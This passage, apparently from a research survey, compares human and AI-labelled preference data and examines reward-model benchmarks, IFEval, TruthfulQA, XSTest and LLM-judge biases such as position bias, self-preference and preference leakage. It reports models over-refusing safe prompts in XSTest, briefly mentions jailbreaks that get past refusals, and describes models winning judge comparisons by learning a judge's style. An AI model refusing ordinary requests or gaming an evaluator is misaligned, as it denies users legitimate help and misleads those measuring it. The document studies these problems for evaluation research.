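Lee and colleagues' experiment gives the cleanest comparison of labels, because their two kinds of reward model learned from the same responses. They tested them on held-out human choices:

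| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Lead of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 5.1 points |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 8.2 points |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 2.4 points |

Training on human labels gave better results than training on synthetic labels in every comparison, but the human labels had an advantage because the test labels came from the same pool of people. Benchmarks with independently checked answers avoid this advantage, and some of the best results on them have come from data that models helped to label.

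Two releases from 2025 show the contrast. HelpSteer3-Preference, from the chip company NVIDIA, is a dataset of human choices. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, people verified some of the labels and language models used those as a guide for labelling the rest. The approximate scores below are for NVIDIA's best conventional reward models and for Skywork's version built on Llama 3.1 8B.

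| | HelpSteer3-Preference | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the better response | People | Mostly models, guided by people |
| Training pairs | About 40,000 | About 26 million |
| Size of the reward model | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| RM-Bench | About 82% | About 93% |
| JudgeBench | About 74% | About 80% |

Skywork's model is smaller, so size cannot explain its lead. The amount of data might, since Skywork used about 650 times as many pairs. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, and Skywork's automatic labels build on human ones. The result is good evidence that AI-assisted labelling can produce an excellent reward model at a scale people could hardly reach alone, but it isn't evidence that one AI label is worth as much as one human label.

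The scores in *RewardBench 2* indicate how much the other differences can matter. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1 when built on Llama 3.1 8B, the highest score reported, but 78.4 when built on Qwen3 8B, so the choice of starting model made a difference of nearly six points. The previous Skywork model on Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.1, so the new data and training recipe together added 11 points. Size made less difference for Malik and colleagues' own reward models, where going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the score from 72.8 to 76.1.

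To isolate the effect of the labels, a team would have to train two copies of the same starting model on the same prompts and response pairs, one with human labels and the other with AI labels.

### Does a better reward model train a better chat model?

Ivison and colleagues trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on each of two datasets. The first was UltraFeedback alone, the synthetic dataset that had done best in their comparison of 14 datasets. The second combined UltraFeedback with human, synthetic and web data from HelpSteer, Nectar, StackExchange, HH and a set of labelled maths solutions.

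Each reward model was then used in two ways. In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one, so the chat model doesn't change. PPO uses the reward model's scores to train the chat model, which here had 13 billion parameters.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16, average | After PPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
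| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

The mixture raised the 13-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the chat model trained with that reward model scored 0.6 points lower. Elsewhere in the 2024 paper, Ivison and colleagues report scores of 61.7 and 62.2 for two models trained with the same setup, so a loss of about half a point may mean nothing. Still, the experiment shows that a very large gain on RewardBench brought no visible improvement in the chat model.

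One possible reason is that the mixture's biggest gain on RewardBench was in safety, where the chat model had little room to improve. The mixture raised the reward model's safety score from 52.2 to 85.9, but the chat model already scored 91.8 on safety tests before PPO. The prompts may also have mattered, because PPO used prompts from UltraFeedback, which suited the reward model trained only on that dataset. But the mixture still trailed, by 60.9 to 61.9, when the team added maths and coding prompts.

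The 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model produced the best chat model, mostly because that chat model was better at maths. The reward model ranked only third of the four on RewardBench, but first with best-of-16 sampling.

Lee and colleagues found a reversal on a smaller scale. They labelled the same summary pairs with a basic prompt and with a detailed one that asked for reasoning. The detailed prompt had higher labeller accuracy (78.0% against 76.1%), but its reward model was less accurate on held-out human choices (74.2% against 77.9%). After reinforcement learning, people preferred the summaries from the detailed-prompt model 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. Labeller accuracy, rather than reward-model accuracy, predicted which model people preferred, but with only two models that could easily be luck, and Lee and colleagues warned against generalising from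 it.

Accuracy measures which response a reward model scores higher, but not by how much, which matters because PPO trains the chat model to maximise the reward. It is also measured on a fixed set of responses, while the chat model keeps changing during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues call a reward model "stale" once the chat model starts writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

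Later work has not settled whether reward-model benchmarks predict the quality of the chat models trained with those reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse chat models. It proposed a replacement benchmark with 18,593 prompts, validated against the results of actual RLHF training. Liu and colleagues reported that *RM-Bench* scores correlate strongly with chat models' performance after PPO training.

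Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a strong correlation for a different kind of test in *Probing Preference Representations*. They freeze the reward model and train a small classifier on its internal representation of a response, to test whether that representation distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. They do the same for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, reached 90.9% on coherence but only 54.5% on harmlessness in the two-way version, a weakness that a single overall score would not show.

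Each of these teams reported a good correlation for its own benchmark. Malik and colleagues point out that such correlations depend on the tests used to evaluate the trained models, so a reader cannot identify the best benchmark by comparing them.

Scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated strongly with the results of best-of-N sampling, but were helpful though less predictive for PPO. A high-scoring reward model could do poorly if it came from a different model family than the chat model it was used to train. A team that compares two preference datasets should therefore train both reward models from the same starting model, preferably one from the chat model's family. This would not have made RewardBench more predictive in Ivison and colleagues' experiment, where all the models already belonged to one family.

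Best-of-N sampling is a useful intermediate check because it tests the reward model on answers the chat model writes. It needs no further training, and both reward models can choose from the same 16 responses, so any difference in the results comes only from their choices. But it gives little evidence of what happens once PPO has moved the chat model away from those answers. A team that uses DPO can run the benchmarks on the rewards in the DPO loss, as Liu and colleagues did.

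## Tests of accuracy, instruction following and safety

Preference training can make a chat model's answers more pleasing to a judge but less accurate or less safe. If the judge overlooks a wrong date in a fluent answer, the model's win rate still rises. Researchers therefore report preference scores alongside results from tests whose answers they can check.

### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can verify. Each prompt has one to three instructions, drawn from 25 types that include word counts, required keywords, JSON format and a ban on commas. One prompt, for example, is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words.

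IFEval gives four accuracy scores. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions it followed. If a model follows both instructions in one prompt but only one of the two in another, its prompt-level accuracy is 50% and its instruction-level accuracy is 75%.

Both have a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also tries removing bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the response if any version passes. A response that fails only because it opens with "Sure, here it is:" can then pass, but so can one that meets the word limit only after a line is removed.

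GPT-4's strict IFEval scores in 2023 were 76.9% for prompts and 83.6% for instructions, and its loose scores were 79.3% and 85.4%. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four measures, which would give GPT-4 81.3%. The IFEval score reported for the same responses can therefore vary by more than 8 points, depending on the measure used.

IFEval checks an answer's form, such as its length, but not its content, so a factually wrong answer can pass. Developers can also train for the test. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B generated synthetic training data from IFEval's own list of instruction types. Synthetic data made this way has an advantage on IFEval over ordinary human comparisons. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction.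 Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on it.

By late 2025 the best models scored close to the maximum on IFEval. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 95.9% for GPT-5. They then wrote sets of ten similar prompts, for example asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400, and counted a success only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell to about 78%. The drop is less serious than it looks, because a model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time.

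Some newer tests include requirements that a short program can't check. According to *LIFT* (2026), ComplexConstraints has 75 public prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts.

### TruthfulQA

For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions designed to lead a model to repeat a common misconception. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

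In the original test, the model writes an answer and people judge whether it is true and whether it is informative. "No comment" counts as true, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by giving that reply to every question. The best GPT-3 setup gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. For a person with internet access, 94% of answers were true and 87% were both true and informative.

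Testers often use a cheaper multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. In the old version, several wrong options could be paraphrases of each other, so a model could rule them out without knowing the answer. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) replaced that format with a choice between one true and one false answer.

Shortcuts remain in the new version. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the true answer without seeing the question, and it was right 83% of the time. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% accuracy with a simple classifier that used only six surface features, such as length, hedging and negation. According to the project's web page, also titled *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared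 with 6% of false ones.

Chat models do not necessarily use a shortcut that a classifier can learn. Nearly all the models in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* did better with two options than with the old, longer lists, which suggests that they gained little from the extra options. "No" is also often the right reply to a question about a misconception. But preference data that teaches a model to favour cautious or negative phrasing could raise its multiple-choice score without making it more truthful. Namjoo and colleagues released a reduced set of 476 pairs in which the six features barely distinguish true answers from false ones.

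### XSTest and harmful requests

A model can look safe because it refuses too much. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also includes 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. For instance, a question about killing a Python process is changed to one about killing a person.

People label each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. The refusal rate should be low on the safe prompts and high on the unsafe ones. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. A fair comparison of two copies of a model therefore requires the same system prompt for both.

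The two refusal rates should be reported separately, because on a combined score over all 450 prompts, a model that refused everything would get 44% and one that answered everything would get 56%, although both would be useless for most purposes.

XSTest has only 25 examples of each type of safe prompt, so one response changes that type's refusal rate by 4 percentage points. All the prompts are single English sentences. Röttger and colleagues say the unsafe prompts are not a comprehensive safety test, and GPT-4 already refused all but one of them in 2023.

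StrongREJECT is one test of whether models comply with harmful requests, and has about 310 prompts. It was designed to account for "empty jailbreaks", which get past a model's refusals but produce nothing useful. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate, whereas StrongREJECT also grades how useful the answer would be. A language model usually does that grading, so the result again depends on a judge.

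### Checks for lost ability

Tests of knowledge, mathematics and code can show whether preference training has damaged a model's existing abilities. Ivison and colleagues used MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, Big Bench Hard for reasoning, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for code. Across 14 preference datasets, the models' MMLU scores stayed within about one point of each other. Coding scores varied more, falling from 45.1 to 39.6 after DPO on preferences from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

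Multiple-choice knowledge tests also have shortcuts, because models can answer some questions from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 41% on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions, whereas random guessing among the ten options would give 10%. They recommend having the model write its own answer and asking another model only whether the answer matches a reference. On difficult maths questions, even a 1.7-billion-parameter model did this matching almost perfectly.

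### Style and substance

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked whether models that model judges score higher also do better on tests with reference answers. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which are both collections of such tests. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. Because the sample was only eight models, the 95% interval for the 0.51 correlation is wide, from about −0.3 to 0.9.

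They then changed Arena-Hard's judging prompt so that the judge compared answers on five criteria as well as overall. These are the average correlations between each criterion and the overall score for four judges:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

In another experiment, the researchers altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, and making the language bland and repetitive lowered it by 8%. Condensing the answers lowered the score by 63%, and making their tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

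To measure substance without a preference judge, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items:

| Part | Items | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge, including maths, code and reasoning | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro, Big Bench Hard |
| Instruction following | 740 | IFEval, part of LiveBench |
| Safety | 129,090 | BBQ, SaladBench, JailbreakHub |

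They use these parts as stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The published margins of error are consistent with pooling all the items in each part, so larger tests appear to count for more. If so, BBQ, a test of social bias, makes up 45% of the safety score, while XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions, makes up only 0.3%. A model that began refusing ordinary questions would score almost as well on safety as before.

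Feuer and colleagues trained or collected many versions of Llama-3-8B. In the SFT stage, larger datasets with more varied prompts tended to give better results on all three parts, especially instruction following. But the model trained on Magpie, a set of 450,000 examples, did worse on every part than the one trained on the smaller Tulu mix, which has 330,000. The Magpie model nevertheless scored much higher with Arena-Hard's judge, at 18.0 compared with 4.3.

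They also trained three of the SFT models further, using DPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows how many points each score changed:

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

World knowledge fell in all three models while the judge's score rose. The changes in instruction following are too small to interpret because each score has a margin of about 3.5 points. Only the Magpie model became clearly safer. The UltraChat model may have become less safe. One table shows its safety score rising by 0.6 points to 48.5 after DPO, but another table in the same work gives the score as 46.8, which would be a loss of 1.1 points.

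### Objections and later results

The near-perfect correlation between style and overall score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same judge gave both scores and a good general impression may have raised the style score. Correctness also correlated strongly with overall score, as is usual when models differ in general ability.

The altered answers are better evidence because Feuer and colleagues changed them on purpose. But the alterations differed greatly in size, since a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence while a factual error may affect only one. Many people would also reject an obnoxious answer. The experiment shows that the judge penalized single errors lightly, but not how much style and accuracy affect its scores in general. Feuer and colleagues also caution against extending their results to every benchmark that uses a model judge.

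Later results also contradict the idea that preference training necessarily costs knowledge. Pyatkin and colleagues report scores for Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, after each stage of training. The last row shows what happened when they trained the DPO version further, using automatic checks of instructions as the reward:

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
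| SFT | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| DPO | 33.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO, then instruction training | 21.3 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

DPO improved all four scores, so the losses in Feuer and colleagues' experiment may come from their dataset or training setup. Instruction training then raised IFEval by 11 points and lowered AlpacaEval by 12, a drop that a team using only IFEval would have missed. The judge's lower score may be justified, because Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task. For example, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word may follow that rule but write a bad recipe.

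### What an average can hide

Many papers combine such tests into one average. Suppose a team trains two copies of a model on different preference datasets and gets these invented scores:

| | Chat win rate | Safety | Instruction following | Maths | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 58 |
| Copy trained on dataset A | 48 | 70 | 62 | 50 | 60 | 58 |
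| Copy trained on dataset B | 32 | 86 | 61 | 51 | 60 | 58 |

Dataset A made the model far better at chat and far less safe, while dataset B changed little. From the average alone, neither dataset appears to have changed anything, and the copies appear equally good. Ivison and colleagues saw a real safety loss of this kind when they trained a model on Chatbot Arena votes.

In an equal-weight average, tests whose scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. Across Ivison and colleagues' 14 datasets, truthfulness scores varied by 14.6 points and factuality scores by 1.0. Differences in truthfulness could therefore create a gap of up to 2.4 points between two datasets' six-category averages, while differences in factuality could create a gap of less than 0.2. A one-point drop can also be more serious on some tests than on others. In win rate it means one fewer preferred answer in a hundred,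 but in safety it may mean one more dangerous answer.

A comparison of synthetic and human preference data should report scores in every category, with margins of error, for the models trained on each kind of data and for the model they started from. It should state which IFEval score it uses and give refusal rates for safe and unsafe prompts separately. If it includes an average, it should state the weights and report the average alongside the category scores.

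## Judge errors that can favour models trained on synthetic data

Suppose GPT-4o chooses the better response in every pair of a synthetic dataset. A team trains one copy of a model on those choices and another on human choices, then asks GPT-4o which copy writes better answers. If the copy trained on GPT-4o's choices wins, it may write better answers, or it may only have learned GPT-4o's preferences. The win rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

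Judge errors bias the comparison when they depend on a trait that only one copy has. Errors that affect both copies equally only make the result less precise.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to pick an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's opening questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed them to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 on only 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Claude-v1 also favoured the name "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants.

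Newer judges vary widely in position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench's human-judged pairs in March and April 2026, measuring how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.5 for GPT-4o, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Running a judge again does not expose this bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts every time but had a position bias of 12.5 points.

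The direction of position bias also varies. In a test on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 794 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders, and one in which it chose the summary shown first both times. The same model had a position bias of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test, so a low bias on one task does not guarantee a low bias on another.

If a tester always showed the synthetic-data copy's answer in the position the judge favours, position bias could add many points to that copy's win rate. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes this advantage. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise call it a tie. Randomising the order also works on a large test, because each copy gets the favoured position about equally often.

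Averaging a judge's verdicts can make two copies of a model look more alike than people would find them. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on 35% of pairs, as GPT-4 did, and one copy wins 60% of the rest. Counting each contradiction as half a win gives that copy 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 50% = 56.5%, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias occurs mostly on close pairs, and two copies of one model produce many close pairs.

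### Length and style

Averaging over answer orders does not correct a judge's bias towards certain kinds of writing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

Simple length bias may have weakened since then. For all 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' test, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. However, they used only one judging prompt, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) still found a length bias in three of its four judges. A length-controlled win rate can remove much of this bias where it exists, but not the advantage a model gains by learning the judge's formatting and phrasing.

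### Self-preference

A judge model that favours its own style might also favour its own answers. In an early test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had little data and did not conclude that the bias was real.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) explains that a strong model may choose its own answer because the answer is better, which makes bias hard to identify. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts "gold" judgments, which stand in for true quality, from the judge's scores. It found that self-preference fell when all the answers were rewritten in one style.

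Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raised a further objection. A model tends to write bad answers to questions it finds hard, and it also judges answers to those questions badly. It may then vote for its own bad answer simply because it is guessing. To test this, they replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked how much the vote changed:

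$$E = v(\text{own}) - v(\text{peer})$$

Here $v$ is the probability that the judge votes for a bad answer over a fixed, better answer to the same question. "Own" is the judge's bad answer, "peer" is an equally bad answer from another model, and $E$ is how much higher $v$ is for the judge's own answer. If the judge is only guessing, $E$ should be about zero.

The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 judges on AlpacaEval:

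| Size of judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's equally bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier experiments and attribute, on average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. The table suggests that this average obscures a difference between small and large judges. The small judges were mostly guessing, but about half of the largest judge's votes for its own worse answers remained unexplained. Evaluation teams usually choose large judges. The labels treated as the true quality of these answers came from a panel of models, not people.

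Labels naming who made a selection can also bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges did not know who had made a selection. Labelling selections of matched quality as the judge's own raised their scores, and labelling them as another's lowered them, whether or not the label was true. Testers should therefore remove model names from everything the judge reads, though this cannot remove a style that a model has learned.

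### Preference leakage

In a comparison of preference datasets, the judge usually grades a model that learned from it, often called its student, rather than its own answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and names the bias. Preference leakage occurs when a judge scores a model too highly because the model's training data came from the judge or a related model.

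They define three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that made the data:

- **Same model:** for example, GPT-4o makes the data and judges the result.
- **Inheritance:** one was fine-tuned from the other, or trained on its outputs.
- **Same family:** the two are different versions or sizes of one line of models, such as GPT or Gemini, and probably share much of their design and training data.

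For the main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. Both were pre-trained models with no instruction training, so they could not have picked up another model's style from it. The fine-tuned models then answered the prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

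The judging was crossed. When GPT-4o's student met Gemini's student, GPT-4o and Gemini both judged the same pairs of answers. If neither judge favoured its own student, the two should report similar win rates. On AlpacaEval 2 they did not:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The leakage score summarises such a table in one number. Let $\mathrm{WR}(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. Then

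$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)-\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}{\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}+\frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j)-\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}{\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)=\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)+\mathrm{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

GPT-4o's student averages (55.1 + 36.8)/2 = 45.95 across the two judges, and the score from its own teacher is 9.15 points higher, or 19.9% of the average. Gemini's student averages 54.05, and its own teacher's score is also 9.15 points higher, or 16.9% of the average. The mean of the two percentages is 18.4%.

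When the students are fairly evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is close to the change in a student's win rate when one judge replaces the other, which here is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points. A comparison of human and synthetic data usually has only one student related to the judge. If both judges in this example were equally biased, a single related judge would raise its student's win rate by about half that amount, or 9 points.

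The results depended heavily on which two models were involved. These are the average leakage scores over both benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Li and colleagues added later:

| Generators, which were also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
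| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Li and colleagues also had three people compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the majority human judgment, Gemini favoured its own student models most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

A leakage score near zero can mean that neither judge is biased or that both favour the same style to the same degree. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated GPT-4o's student by 10 points, their win rates would agree and the score would be zero.

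### What makes leakage stronger or weaker

To vary the relation between generator and judge, Li and colleagues kept to GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students:

| Relation | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data for a new Mistral student. The bias was almost as strong after this extra generation. In the same-series row, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The last row used older, weaker judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, so some of the drop may come from noisier judging rather than a more distant relation.

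The training method had an even larger effect. The leakage score was 23.6% with SFT, 5.2% with DPO, and −2.7% when the student received no training but saw four of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt.

The DPO result is the most relevant to preference data, but its cause is unclear. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on human-written answers. They then took pairs of responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose the better response in each pair. The experiment therefore changed both the training method and what the related model supplied. The score may be lower because of DPO itself, as Li and colleagues suggest, or because the student never trained on text written by the judge.

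If a model only labelled existing responses, the DPO scores of 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.7% on Arena-Hard are the better guide to the bias. Halving them, as before, implies an unfair gain of roughly 1 to 4 points. If the model also wrote the responses, and the team fine-tuned on the chosen ones before DPO, the bias could be nearer to the SFT result. Even a gain of 4 points can exceed the real difference between two preference datasets.

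Li and colleagues also replaced part of the 30,000 examples with human-written answers or with answers from many other models, leaving 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the original generator. The leakage score rose with the original generator's share. There was no threshold below which leakage disappeared, so mixing in human data reduces it but does not eliminate it.

Smaller students tended to show more leakage, though it did not fall with every increase in size. Average leakage was 35.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 student and 27.9% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Maths questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage, while writing and programming showed more.

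### How judges pick out their students

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognise their own students' answers, their accuracy ranged from 29.8% to 53.2%, no better than guessing. But a small text classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain recognisable traces of the students' teachers.

To find out which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed style, to 9.8% when it removed formatting, and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2%, respectively. Style and formatting contribute to the bias, but having a single model rewrite the answers also makes them more alike, which could account for part of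 every drop.

### Checks, objections and attempted fixes

Li and colleagues ran the main experiment three times, and the results varied little. When they reworded the judging prompts, the leakage scores for GPT-4o and Gemini stayed well above zero, but the Arena-Hard score rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. A resampling test over Arena-Hard's 500 prompts found significant leakage for the four pairs of student models that involved Gemini, but no significant leakage for the two that compared GPT-4o with Llama. The average leakage score was 32.1% in Chinese and 25.7% in English.

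All these checks come from the same team. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied the reverse case and found that judges fine-tuned on GPT-4's verdicts favoured GPT-4's answers far more than their quality justified.

Roytburg and colleagues object that much apparent bias is guessing, and guessing could also explain some measured preference leakage. Two judges that differ only in accuracy can produce a leakage score above zero, because the less accurate one reports win rates closer to 50%. But guessing cannot move a win rate past 50%. In the worked case above, GPT-4o and Gemini disagreed about which student was better, so at least one of them systematically favoured one student's answers.

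The effect of leakage on public leaderboards is less certain. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, trained on conversations with ChatGPT, ranked on average 1.33 places higher there than on Chatbot Arena. With so few models, a difference of about one place is weak evidence.

They also tried to correct the judge. They collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, and measured the judge's "error bias", the difference between how often it wrongly favoured one side and how often it wrongly favoured the other. An error bias of zero would mean its mistakes were balanced.

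| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One overall adjustment | 20.7 |
| Adjustment based on similar cases | 7.3 |

Telling the judge to be fair did not reduce its bias. Neither did paraphrasing, although rewriting had lowered the leakage score in the other experiment. The only method that worked well used separate examples to estimate the judge's bias in similar cases.

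### Choosing an unrelated judge

The easiest precaution is to use a judge with no known connection to the training data. This requires a list of every model that wrote prompts or responses, chose between responses, or supplied SFT examples. The judge should come from a different family from all of them. An open judge that appears unrelated can still be connected to the data if its developers trained it on GPT-4's verdicts and GPT-4 is on the list.

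Developers often do not disclose a model's training data, so some connections between models remain hidden. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes looking for these connections in the models' mistakes, because two independent models should not make the same errors much more often than their individual error rates would predict.

An unrelated judge also has to judge the specific task well. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Agreement rates can also make a judge look better than it is. On MT-Bench, about 85% agreement with people corresponded to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two answers were preferred equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Part of the difference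 probably comes from ties, which the agreement rate leaves out.

Using two or three judges from different developers is better than using one, provided the team reports each judge's win rate separately. If a related judge favours the copy trained on synthetic data and an unrelated one does not, the lead is suspect. Even if the judges agree, they may share a preference that people don't have. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama could not rule this out, so human verdicts are needed to settle it.

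### Correcting a win rate with human verdicts

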